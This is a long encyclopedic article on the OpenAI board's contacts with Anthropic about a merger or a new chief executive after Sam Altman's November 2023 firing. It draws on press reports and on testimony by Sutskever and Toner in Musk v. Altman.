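# The OpenAI board's November 2023 approach to Anthropic about a merger or a new chief executive

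## OpenAI, Anthropic and the firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. That weekend the remaining directors spoke with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. The talks ended without an agreement, and Altman returned within days. The people involved have since given conflicting accounts of who started the talks and how much the directors wanted a merger. They gave some of these accounts under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

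### OpenAI's governance in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would take billions of dollars, and they created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. They all signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, shareholders have held ordinary stock, with no cap on returns, since a reorganisation in October 2025, though the non-profit keeps control.

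The non-profit's board governed the whole group and could dismiss its chief executive. Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to the company and its shareholders, who can vote them out. OpenAI's directors owed theirs to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors had no vote. Three days after the firing, Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion but held no board seat. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally".

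Investors had other ways to press the directors. They could withhold future funding, depending on the terms of their deals, and Microsoft could withhold the computing on which OpenAI's models ran. The staff could also leave. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests in its chapter on corporate governance that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments if a supplier and a workforce could reverse the board's decision to fire Altman. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from Columbia Law School's blog, focuses on the directors themselves, because the charity's purposes depended on how they carried out their duties.

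A commitment in OpenAI's Charter, restated in the 2019 announcement, is directly relevant to the talks with Anthropic. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even if investors received little or nothing, to avoid a competitive race in which safety would suffer. It had therefore warned its investors of this possibility four years before the talks. It is a separate question whether Anthropic fitted that description in 2023, and whether the Charter's drafters had in mind an occasion like the weekend after a firing.

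OpenAI's board had six members in early November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, meaning they were not employees: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had published a paper in October that praised Anthropic. After the firing, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner remained on the board.

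In March 2019 the board had eight members, including the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy that funded work on AI risk. All three had left by late 2023. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, cited the New York Times story of the same title as reporting that the directors had quarrelled for over a year, particularly about whom to appoint to the empty seats. The firing was possible because the board had shrunk to six members, so four votes were enough. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with him.

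The 2019 rules also allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on decisions in which investors' interests and the mission might conflict. If that rule still applied in 2023, it seems to have covered a merger that cut investors' returns. Sutskever held equity in OpenAI and the three independent directors did not, so they might have been the only ones able to vote.

### Anthropic and the Amodeis' break with Altman

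Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016, rose to vice-president of research, and led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela, a former executive at the payments company Stripe, also joined and managed technical teams. She was married to Karnofsky, who was then on OpenAI's board. In December 2020 Dario and six colleagues announced at an all-staff video meeting that they were leaving to start an organisation devoted to AI safety. Daniela left too, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021.

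Dario Amodei has become blunter in public about why he left OpenAI. In a July 2023 interview, which appeared in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that Anthropic's founders had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that scale alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed work of its own. He also said that the founders trusted each other and wanted to work together. He did not cite Altman as a reason. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg, as reported by Business Today, that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

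The earlier reticence may have been contractual. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, published a long account of the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, the departing group had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff and then could not poach for a year, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

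Roose describes a loss of trust that built up over three years, starting in 2017 with Brockman and Sutskever's idea of raising money by having governments pay for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Amodei wrote that this would feed an arms race. OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. A later quarrel concerned the Charter's promise to merge with or assist a safer project. During talks over a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei, whom the directors later spoke to about a merger, wanted the contract to bar Microsoft from blocking such a step. According to Amodei's account, which 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) relays from Roose, Altman agreed to deal with the matter, did not secure the term, and left Amodei with a false impression of what had happened. Altman does not remember the dispute.

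Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, whose 2026 account To Vima republished, pay more attention to disputes over power and credit. In 2018, they write, Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman accepted, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did the job badly. Further fights followed over whether Brockman could work on the language models and who received credit for them. At the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. Roose adds another condition, that the safety team should have the power to stop a product release. The two sets of terms are compatible, and both would have reduced Altman's authority.

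Amodei's former colleagues at OpenAI told Roose that he used safety to win arguments, and some managers suspected he was seeking control. In a June 2026 story that Daily Sabah also ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Reuters reported that many employees saw the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach.

The New York Times made a stronger claim in November 2023, in a passage that Willison quoted. Citing three people familiar with the attempt, it reported that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic and other researchers had gone to the board to try to push Altman out, and left after they failed. Later reporting only partly supports this. Reuters did not repeat it. Hagey and Jin describe a confrontation in early 2020 in which Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Both denied it, and the executive whom Altman named as his source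 said she had no idea what he was talking about. Sending the board negative feedback also falls well short of asking it to dismiss the chief executive.

If the Times was right, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley may have heard Amodei's case against Altman before the talks of November 2023 and declined to act on it, since all three had been directors since at least March 2019. Amodei's opinion had not softened since then. Roose reports that Amodei had called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in Anthropic's internal messages, and that during the 2023 crisis a communications executive asked him to delete the remark in case it leaked.

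### The two companies in November 2023

OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic. It had about 750 employees when it fired Altman, while Anthropic had had about 160 that summer, already three times the 50 or so its founders had planned for. Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in April 2023, after Microsoft invested $10 billion, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*. By November, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was in its final stages. The firing put the sale in doubt within a day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), which cited The Information. Many employees therefore had an immediate financial stake in who was chief executive.

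Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Google, Amazon and Salesforce, and Amazon was offering Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to business customers through its cloud service. A merger would have made Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which compete in cloud computing, backers of the same company. It would also have put Anthropic's chief executive in charge of OpenAI, the larger company.

The companies also had different legal forms. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Unlike OpenAI, it had no non-profit parent and had not capped its investors' returns. Both companies said they aimed to develop powerful AI safely, so there was at least an argument for a merger under the Charter.

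OpenAI and Anthropic were also direct competitors. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, Altman heard rumours of the project that November and told staff to get a chatbot out as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. The merger clause was meant to prevent races much like this one.

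### The firing on 17 November

The board announced its decision in a public statement on a Friday. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Altman left both the company and the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO while the directors looked for a permanent successor. Brockman lost his seat on the board and his position as chair. The directors expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

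Almost nobody outside the board had warning. Brockman wrote on X that he had not known about the meeting in advance, although a chair would normally call it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision a minute before it became public, according to an Axios report cited by Confino. The directors named no incident to support the charge, so employees and investors had to guess at the cause. Toner gave a partial explanation in testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported her as saying that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight.

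Much of the written case against Altman came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever compiled before the firing at the independent directors' request. He sent it only to them because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them, and he used a disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought dismissal was the right response. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he later testified that he had not checked several of her accounts with the people concerned.

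The memo also mentions the Amodeis. As one example of Altman setting people against each other, Sutskever cited that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired when Amodei still worked there. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He testified that he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

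## The weekend search for a new chief executive and the first reports

After the firing, the directors spent two days negotiating with Altman over his return while looking for a replacement. They approached Amodei as part of that search. The approach became public on Monday 20 November, after the board had appointed someone else.

### Murati and the talks over Altman's return

Investors began trying to bring Altman back within a day. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, he was considering returning but told investors he would want a new board and governance structure. He was also discussing a new company that would hire former OpenAI staff.

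On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to employees that the firing had surprised management too and was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices. The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) reported in an update that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that night that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman back.

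Murati, the interim CEO, supported Altman's return, although she had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo. By midday on Sunday, Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's headquarters, and Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing the directors to resign and reinstate him. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that Nadella was leading the talks between the factions. The directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not done so, and they were vetting possible replacements. The two sides could not agree on the new board's members or role, and they missed a deadline of 5pm on Sunday, San Francisco time.

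Murati acted before there was an agreement. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported late on Sunday that she was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. Her text messages with Altman, which became public through Musk v. Altman, suggest that she had already rehired him. He asked whether D'Angelo knew about it, and she said yes.

In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field counts 78 messages between Altman and Murati over 14 hours. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Later Murati told Altman that things looked "directionally very bad". The directors had explained to her why they had removed him, and they wanted a new chief executive that night other than Altman or Murati. Altman asked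 why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Field puts that exchange at about 2:30am on Monday, but The Verge had reported Shear's appointment by 9:21pm on Sunday, San Francisco time. The messages' timestamps may be in Coordinated Universal Time, which would put the exchange at 6:30pm on Sunday in San Francisco, after the missed deadline and before the news about Shear.

That Sunday, the directors issued a statement calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name on a statement that seems to have been this one.

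### Friedman, Wang, Amodei and Shear

The board offered the post of interim CEO to at least two people before Shear took it. They were Nat Friedman, an AI start-up investor who had run GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Both declined, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter. Kate Clark, one of the reporters on that story, wrote in a post reproduced by Search Engine Journal (2023) that the board asked Friedman on Sunday.

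Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, accepted the job the same day. Late on Sunday, Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not return and that Shear would take over. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted that Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

The date of the directors' approach to Amodei is less certain. The Information and Reuters, which broke the story, place it after Friday's firing but do not name a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* says that Amodei refused and the board then turned to Friedman and Wang. If that order and Clark's date for Friedman are both right, Amodei had refused by some point on Sunday. But The Decoder was summarising The Information's reporting, and The Information itself said that the board had approached four people without saying who came first.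 It said only that Shear "eventually" took the interim job.

Later testimony makes an early date more likely. A former OpenAI executive said in a deposition that the directors considered the merger "extremely briefly" before moving on to other ideas, according to the June 2026 Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. Toner testified that a merger came up on a late-night call, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a short summary of an AOL article. Since Shear had the job by Sunday evening, that call probably took place on Friday or Saturday night. The talks with Altman were under way for most of that time, so the directors may have been considering a merger while telling him that they wanted him back.

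The board asked Friedman, Wang and Shear to serve as interim CEO, but the reports about Amodei describe him replacing Altman and don't suggest that the post was temporary. Merging two companies under an interim CEO would also make little sense. Amodei may therefore have been the only one of the four whom the directors wanted as the permanent successor they had promised on 17 November.

### Microsoft's offer, the employees' letter and Altman's return

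Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella confirmed that Shear was the new interim CEO and announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, VentureBeat reported. He also offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work there under Altman. Staff now had jobs to go to if they left, which made a threat to resign much more credible. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned to join his company.

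On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. They threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

The number of signatures rose through the day. Tech Monitor (2023) gave an early count of 505. The Decoder (2023) reported about 650 and later 730. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed by the end of Monday.

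Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever signed it too, although he had told the staff the night before that Altman would not return. His signature left Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as the three directors who had not signed.

Murati had not expected a letter to work. When Altman asked whether it was time to send it, she said the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. She was more hopeful early Monday, when she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the OpenAI team, because she feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", presumably Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

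The three directors did not give way on Monday. But according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, their own appointee, Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

OpenAI announced early on Wednesday 22 November that it had agreed in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased", Fortune (2023) reported. D'Angelo was the only director from the time of the approach to Anthropic who kept his seat.

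### What The Information and Reuters reported

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information broke the story on 20 November, citing one person with direct knowledge. This person said the directors had approached Amodei about a possible merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei "quickly turned down the CEO offer due to his position at Anthropic". Palazzolo added that it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to serious discussion, and in a newsletter the next day she wrote that the idea had not got very far.

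The same day, Dastin and Dugar reported in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger, citing two people briefed on the matter. The Information had reported his refusal of the CEO offer but not of the merger. The Reuters report is weaker corroboration than it may look, because its sources were briefed by others, and their information may have come from The Information's source or someone that source had spoken to.

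The two reports agree that the board made the approach and that Amodei turned down the job. Later reporting doesn't contradict either point, but it complicates the picture of a quick refusal. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's 2025 deposition, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. Toner disputes Sutskever's account of the talks. The quick refusal and Sutskever's account could both be partly true if Amodei turned down the CEO offer at once and Anthropic took longer to decide on the merger.

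Palazzolo thought Amodei was in some ways a logical choice, given the quarrels over AI safety before Altman's firing and Amodei's reasons for leaving OpenAI. But Lightcap had already told the staff that safety practices were not the cause of the firing, and Shear also denied that safety was the reason.

Anthropic had recently sought a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, around a third of OpenAI's, but it had less need of a merger than its size would suggest. More than 100 OpenAI customers contacted it that weekend, according to The Decoder, so it could gain business from the crisis without taking on OpenAI's investors, its governance dispute or its staff, most of whom wanted Altman back.

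Three people familiar with the events told Reuters in 2026 that the proposal angered many of those employees when they heard about it, and that the anger continued after Altman returned. This anger probably does not explain the letter. More than 700 people had signed it by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and Palazzolo wrote that she learned of the approach only that night. Some employees could have heard of it earlier from colleagues, but the passages of the letter that the press quoted are about Altman, Brockman and Murati.

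OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters in 2023, and D'Angelo did not immediately respond. Dastin and Dugar's story contains no comment from Anthropic. No known public statement by Amodei or Anthropic, from that week or since, confirms, denies or explains the refusal. When Reuters returned to the subject in a June 2026 story about the rivalry between the two chief executives, both companies declined to comment on the rivalry. The reason given for Amodei's refusal, his position at Anthropic, therefore comes only from one anonymous person.

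Both reports attribute the approach to the board, but neither names a director. One director might have telephoned an acquaintance, or all four might have acted on a joint decision. This matters because the directors were not united that weekend. D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement that Altman might accept, and Sutskever had changed sides by Monday. Someone at Anthropic might also have contacted a director first, and the board's approach might have been a reply. Anonymous sources who knew only that the two sides had talked might not have known who called whom.

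The reports also don't make clear whether the directors made one proposal or two. The Information described the merger as a way to recruit Amodei, while Reuters described a job and a possible merger, both of which he declined. If the directors first asked Amodei to leave Anthropic and run OpenAI, his position at Anthropic was reason enough to refuse, and they may then have suggested a merger to remove that obstacle. If they proposed the job and the merger together, his position explains much less of his refusal, because a merger would have let him lead OpenAI without giving up Anthropic.

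## Sutskever's 2025 deposition and Toner's denial

Sutskever gave the first sworn account of the talks to become public. He testified in a pretrial deposition for Musk v. Altman in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. In that case Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, accuses the company and its leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, was a witness and not a party to the case. His lawyers designated the transcript highly confidential, but excerpts became public about a month later, and The Information and other outlets reported on them.

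### Questions from OpenAI's lawyer

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked the questions about the merger late in the day, after a series of questions about Toner's ties to Anthropic. OpenAI had an interest in the answers because a jury might think less of the directors' judgment of Altman if they had been willing to give a rival control of the company a day after firing him. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that Eddy's questions about the board were irrelevant. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant to the case.

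Eddy first asked whether any director had received outreach from Anthropic that month, wording that suggested Anthropic had moved first. Sutskever said he had heard speculation but had no direct confirmation. He did know that there had been a merger proposal. When Eddy asked him to describe it, he said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. He then said that "they reached out with a proposal to be merged with OpenAI" and to take over its leadership.

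Sutskever first dated the talks to Saturday 18 November, then said they could have been on Sunday. He was sure they were not on Monday. By his account, then, they took place before the board appointed Shear, and probably before Friedman and Wang turned down the same post.

### The two calls

Sutskever described two calls. The first was among the directors, and Toner told the others about the proposal. The second was with Anthropic's leadership, and he remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei taking part, along with at least one other person from Anthropic whom he could not name. He recalled that the Anthropic side expressed excitement about a merger and described practical challenges it would face.

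This is the strongest part of his testimony because he was on both calls. He could testify firsthand that Toner told the directors about the proposal, but he could not say how she had learned of it.

Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" because he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. When Eddy asked why not, he said only, "I just didn't want to." Two reasons are plausible. Amodei had once said he would stay at OpenAI only if Sutskever and Brockman were not in charge, and a merger would have put Amodei above Sutskever. Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to survive. In another part of the deposition, which the journalist Heath quotes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, he said he stopped supporting Altman's dismissal because he thought the company "would be destroyed".

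Sutskever's evidence about the other directors is much weaker. He said they were "a lot more supportive" than he was. When Eddy asked whether that was true of all of them, he answered that at the very least none were unsupportive. He did not definitely remember anyone advocating a merger. He recalled Toner as the most supportive, but did not cite anything she or the others had said. These are the impressions of someone who strongly disliked the idea, recalled nearly two years later. A director who only wanted to hear Anthropic out could have seemed a lot more supportive to him.

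Sutskever said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly". He confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that the talks had taken place, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. In June 2026, Reuters quoted a deposition by an unnamed former executive to the same effect as Sutskever's description, but that executive was probably Sutskever, so the story should not count as independent confirmation.

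### Toner's reply

Toner responded on X soon after the excerpts came out. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reproduces her post, in which she wrote, "This part is false." She said she was not the one who set up the call between the board and Anthropic. She also disputed Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

In her post, Toner did not deny Sutskever's claims that the board spoke with Anthropic, that she told the other directors about the proposal, or that the Amodeis were enthusiastic. She also did not name the person who had arranged the call.

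Toner and Sutskever contradict each other less than they seem to about the origin of the call. He had said he did not know who contacted whom, but both possibilities he mentioned had Toner making or receiving the contact, and her post appears to reject that assumption. If another director or an intermediary had set up the call, Toner could have told the board about it without having initiated it. Some coverage exaggerated the conflict. Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he said only that she told the board about it and seemed the most supportive.

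The disagreement about the directors' support matters more because it affects the explanation of why the merger failed. If Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had all wanted a merger, they could have outvoted Sutskever. On his account, the board may have had a majority for the idea, and Anthropic's practical concerns stopped it. On Toner's account there was no such majority, and the merger might have failed even if Anthropic had been eager for it.

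Sutskever and Toner could also have meant different things by "support". At the 2026 trial, the court heard Toner describe the idea as "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. This does not contradict her post, because a director can consider an option without favouring it. But it shows that she was open to discussing an idea that Sutskever opposed outright, and he might have remembered that openness as support.

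In *OpenAI*, a post about the testimony, the blogger thezvi called Toner's correction highly credible. The post gives no evidence for trusting her memory of the other directors' views over Sutskever's. But Toner is plainly the better witness to her own part in arranging the call, because Sutskever said he did not know what part she played.

### Who made the first contact

Many readers concluded from the deposition that Anthropic had approached OpenAI. In a short blog post, Reece (2025) quoted a summary in which Anthropic "reached out with a proposal to merge with OpenAI and take over leadership". The summary omits the first half of Sutskever's answer, in which he said he did not know who had contacted whom.

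The remaining half is ambiguous in any case. "They" most naturally means Anthropic, since only Anthropic could merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever may have meant that Anthropic made the proposal, regardless of which side called first. But he had heard about it from Toner, and he had just told Eddy that he could not confirm any outreach from Anthropic. His description of the second call also fits a company responding to someone else's idea, since people who have just proposed a merger are less likely to say they are excited about it and then list the difficulties.

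Both 2023 reports, however, attribute the approach to the board. Their sources were anonymous, and someone close to Anthropic would have had a reason to say that the board approached the company. Even so, The Information's source, who had direct knowledge, is better evidence of who initiated contact than a witness who testified that he did not know. The board's side more likely did, although the public evidence does not identify the person.

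If Toner did not arrange the call, D'Angelo and McCauley are obvious candidates. D'Angelo had a business connection with Anthropic because his company, Quora, ran Poe, which gave users access to Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Toner testified, in a passage Heath quotes, that this was the one thing Altman had told D'Angelo he disliked about Poe. The connection would have made it easy for D'Angelo to call Anthropic, but there is no evidence that he did. A third party who knew both sides might also have made the introduction.

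### The practical obstacles

Sutskever recalled that the proposal "did not continue", and the main reason he gave was that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. When Eddy asked whether he knew what they were, Sutskever said no. He had presumably forgotten, since he had heard Anthropic's leaders describe them on the call.

Commentators have speculated about the obstacles. Marketing AI Institute wrote that they were "likely related to the complex investor agreements both companies held". The article cites nothing to support this, but it is a reasonable guess. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath reproduces, Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI entitled it to 49 per cent of the profits and gave it rights to all the intellectual property that OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except AGI. Anthropic would have had to find out whether those rights would extend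 to its own models after a merger, and its investors, Google and Amazon, would have wanted to know too.

Amodei had particular reason to worry about this because, by his account, he had fallen out with Altman over whether Microsoft could block a merger with a safer project. Later agreements may have changed Microsoft's rights, but Amodei would have known better than most outsiders that Microsoft might have a say.

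Besides investors, another possible difficulty was that by Saturday OpenAI's executives and backers were already working to bring Altman back, so Anthropic might have taken over a company whose managers wanted somebody else to run it. Anthropic's leaders may also have cited practical problems as a polite way to decline. Sutskever's testimony fits any of these explanations.

Sutskever's account does not fit the retellings in which the two companies nearly merged. The blogger ppb1701, in *Disappearing Emails*, wrote during the 2026 trial that OpenAI "came within days of merging with Anthropic". Sutskever described one call with Anthropic and no terms, vote or draft agreement. ppb1701 also treats Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission as an argument for the merger. But Sutskever testified that she was answering executives who had warned what would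 happen if Altman did not return. Sun (2025), in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, made a milder claim, that the board "seriously discussed" a merger. That is hard to reconcile with "extremely briefly", although Anthropic's chief executive did join the discussion.

### A quick refusal and an excited call

Sutskever's memory of excitement is compatible with the 2023 reports of a quick refusal, because everything he described could have happened within a day. Anthropic's leaders might have welcomed the idea on the call, set out the problems, and decided against it a few hours later, which would have seemed like a quick refusal to someone who heard only the outcome.

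Still, the deposition shows that the merger proposal led to a call between the directors and several of Anthropic's leaders, who did not immediately reject it. Amodei presumably would not have brought his sister and at least one other colleague to the call if he had already decided to refuse.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the board wanted. The Information had described the merger as a way to recruit Amodei, but Sutskever described a single proposal, in which Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and lead it, and did not mention a separate CEO offer. Another director might have asked Amodei about the job without Sutskever on the call. Eddy did not ask about a job offer, so Sutskever's silence on it is weak evidence that there was none.

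### What the two witnesses had at stake

Sutskever had a large financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. His lawyer told him not to give its value, and he said only that it had increased since he left. In text messages disclosed in January 2026 and reported by Heath, Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them. The difference suggests that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time of the talks. At the trial, he put his stake at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

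Sutskever also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, because he had received no bills and did not know who else it could be. Companies often cover former executives' legal costs. He said he had not discussed the lawsuit with Altman or anyone else at OpenAI.

These interests gave Sutskever a reason to want OpenAI to win the lawsuit. They do not explain his testimony well, because much of it, including his case against Altman, hurt the company. On the merger, he repeatedly declined to say more than he knew, even when a firmer answer would have suited OpenAI's lawyer. That caution is consistent with what he told Eddy, that relying on Murati's accounts had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

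His equity might have influenced his view of the merger, since the deal could have reduced the value of his shares. But he testified that he was not worried that Saturday about losing his equity. He may not have been neutral about Toner either. He said he had at one point supported removing her from the board, after she published the paper that praised Anthropic.

Toner's reputation depended on how people understood the firing. In December 2023, she said that the directors had dismissed Altman over trust and had meant to strengthen OpenAI (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam*). A plan to hand the company to its main rival would undermine that explanation, especially if she had started it a month after praising that rival in print. She therefore had a clear motive to play down both her role and the board's interest.

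Toner made her denial in a social media post, not under oath. But she also gave a deposition in the same lawsuit in 2025, so a false statement about the call would have been risky. Lawyers could have compared it with her testimony and with the recollections of the other participants. That makes her claim about the call more believable. It adds less support to her claim about the other directors, because two honest people could interpret or remember differently how far someone supported an idea during a hurried weekend. Only McCauley and D'Angelo could describe their own views first-hand, and part of McCauley's deposition became public in January 2026.

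## The 2026 trial and the argument over the board's judgment

The trial of Musk v. Altman opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Jurors heard about the merger talks from a recording of Toner's deposition on 7 May and from Sutskever in person on 11 May. Other testimony described how quickly the directors lost the support of OpenAI's managers after firing Altman, which helps explain why they considered a merger.

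### Toner's testimony

Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that the directors had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner testified that it had seemed to her "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever had described only a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership, so Toner's testimony is better evidence that the directors considered Amodei for the job. It is unclear from the reported passages whether anyone offered it to him.

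The jury heard this in May 2026, but Toner said it in a deposition that Heath dates to 2025. The court unsealed parts of the deposition in January 2026. Soon after Sutskever's account came out, Toner denied on X that she had set up the call with Anthropic. She had probably testified by then, because OpenAI (2025) asked the judge on 17 October to decide the case without a trial, and lawyers usually finish questioning witnesses before they file such a motion. If so, she had already told the lawyers that she was open to a merger, and did not soften her position under pressure from Sutskever's account.

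According to Vocolife, unnamed "former OpenAI board members" also called the merger "extremely risky". The phrase most likely came from Toner or McCauley, since the summary names no other former director. If either of them saw the merger that way during the weekend, it is harder to believe Sutskever's impression that the other directors were a lot more supportive than he was. But the judgment may equally have been made in hindsight, two years later.

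### Murati, McCauley and the pressure on the board

The directors had counted on Murati to hold the company together. On 16 November, the day before the announcement, all four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim CEO. Toner testified, Field reports, that Murati then told them she did not want the post unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, because her complaints about Altman had helped to persuade the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also called Murati "remarkably passive" and said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team what part she had played.

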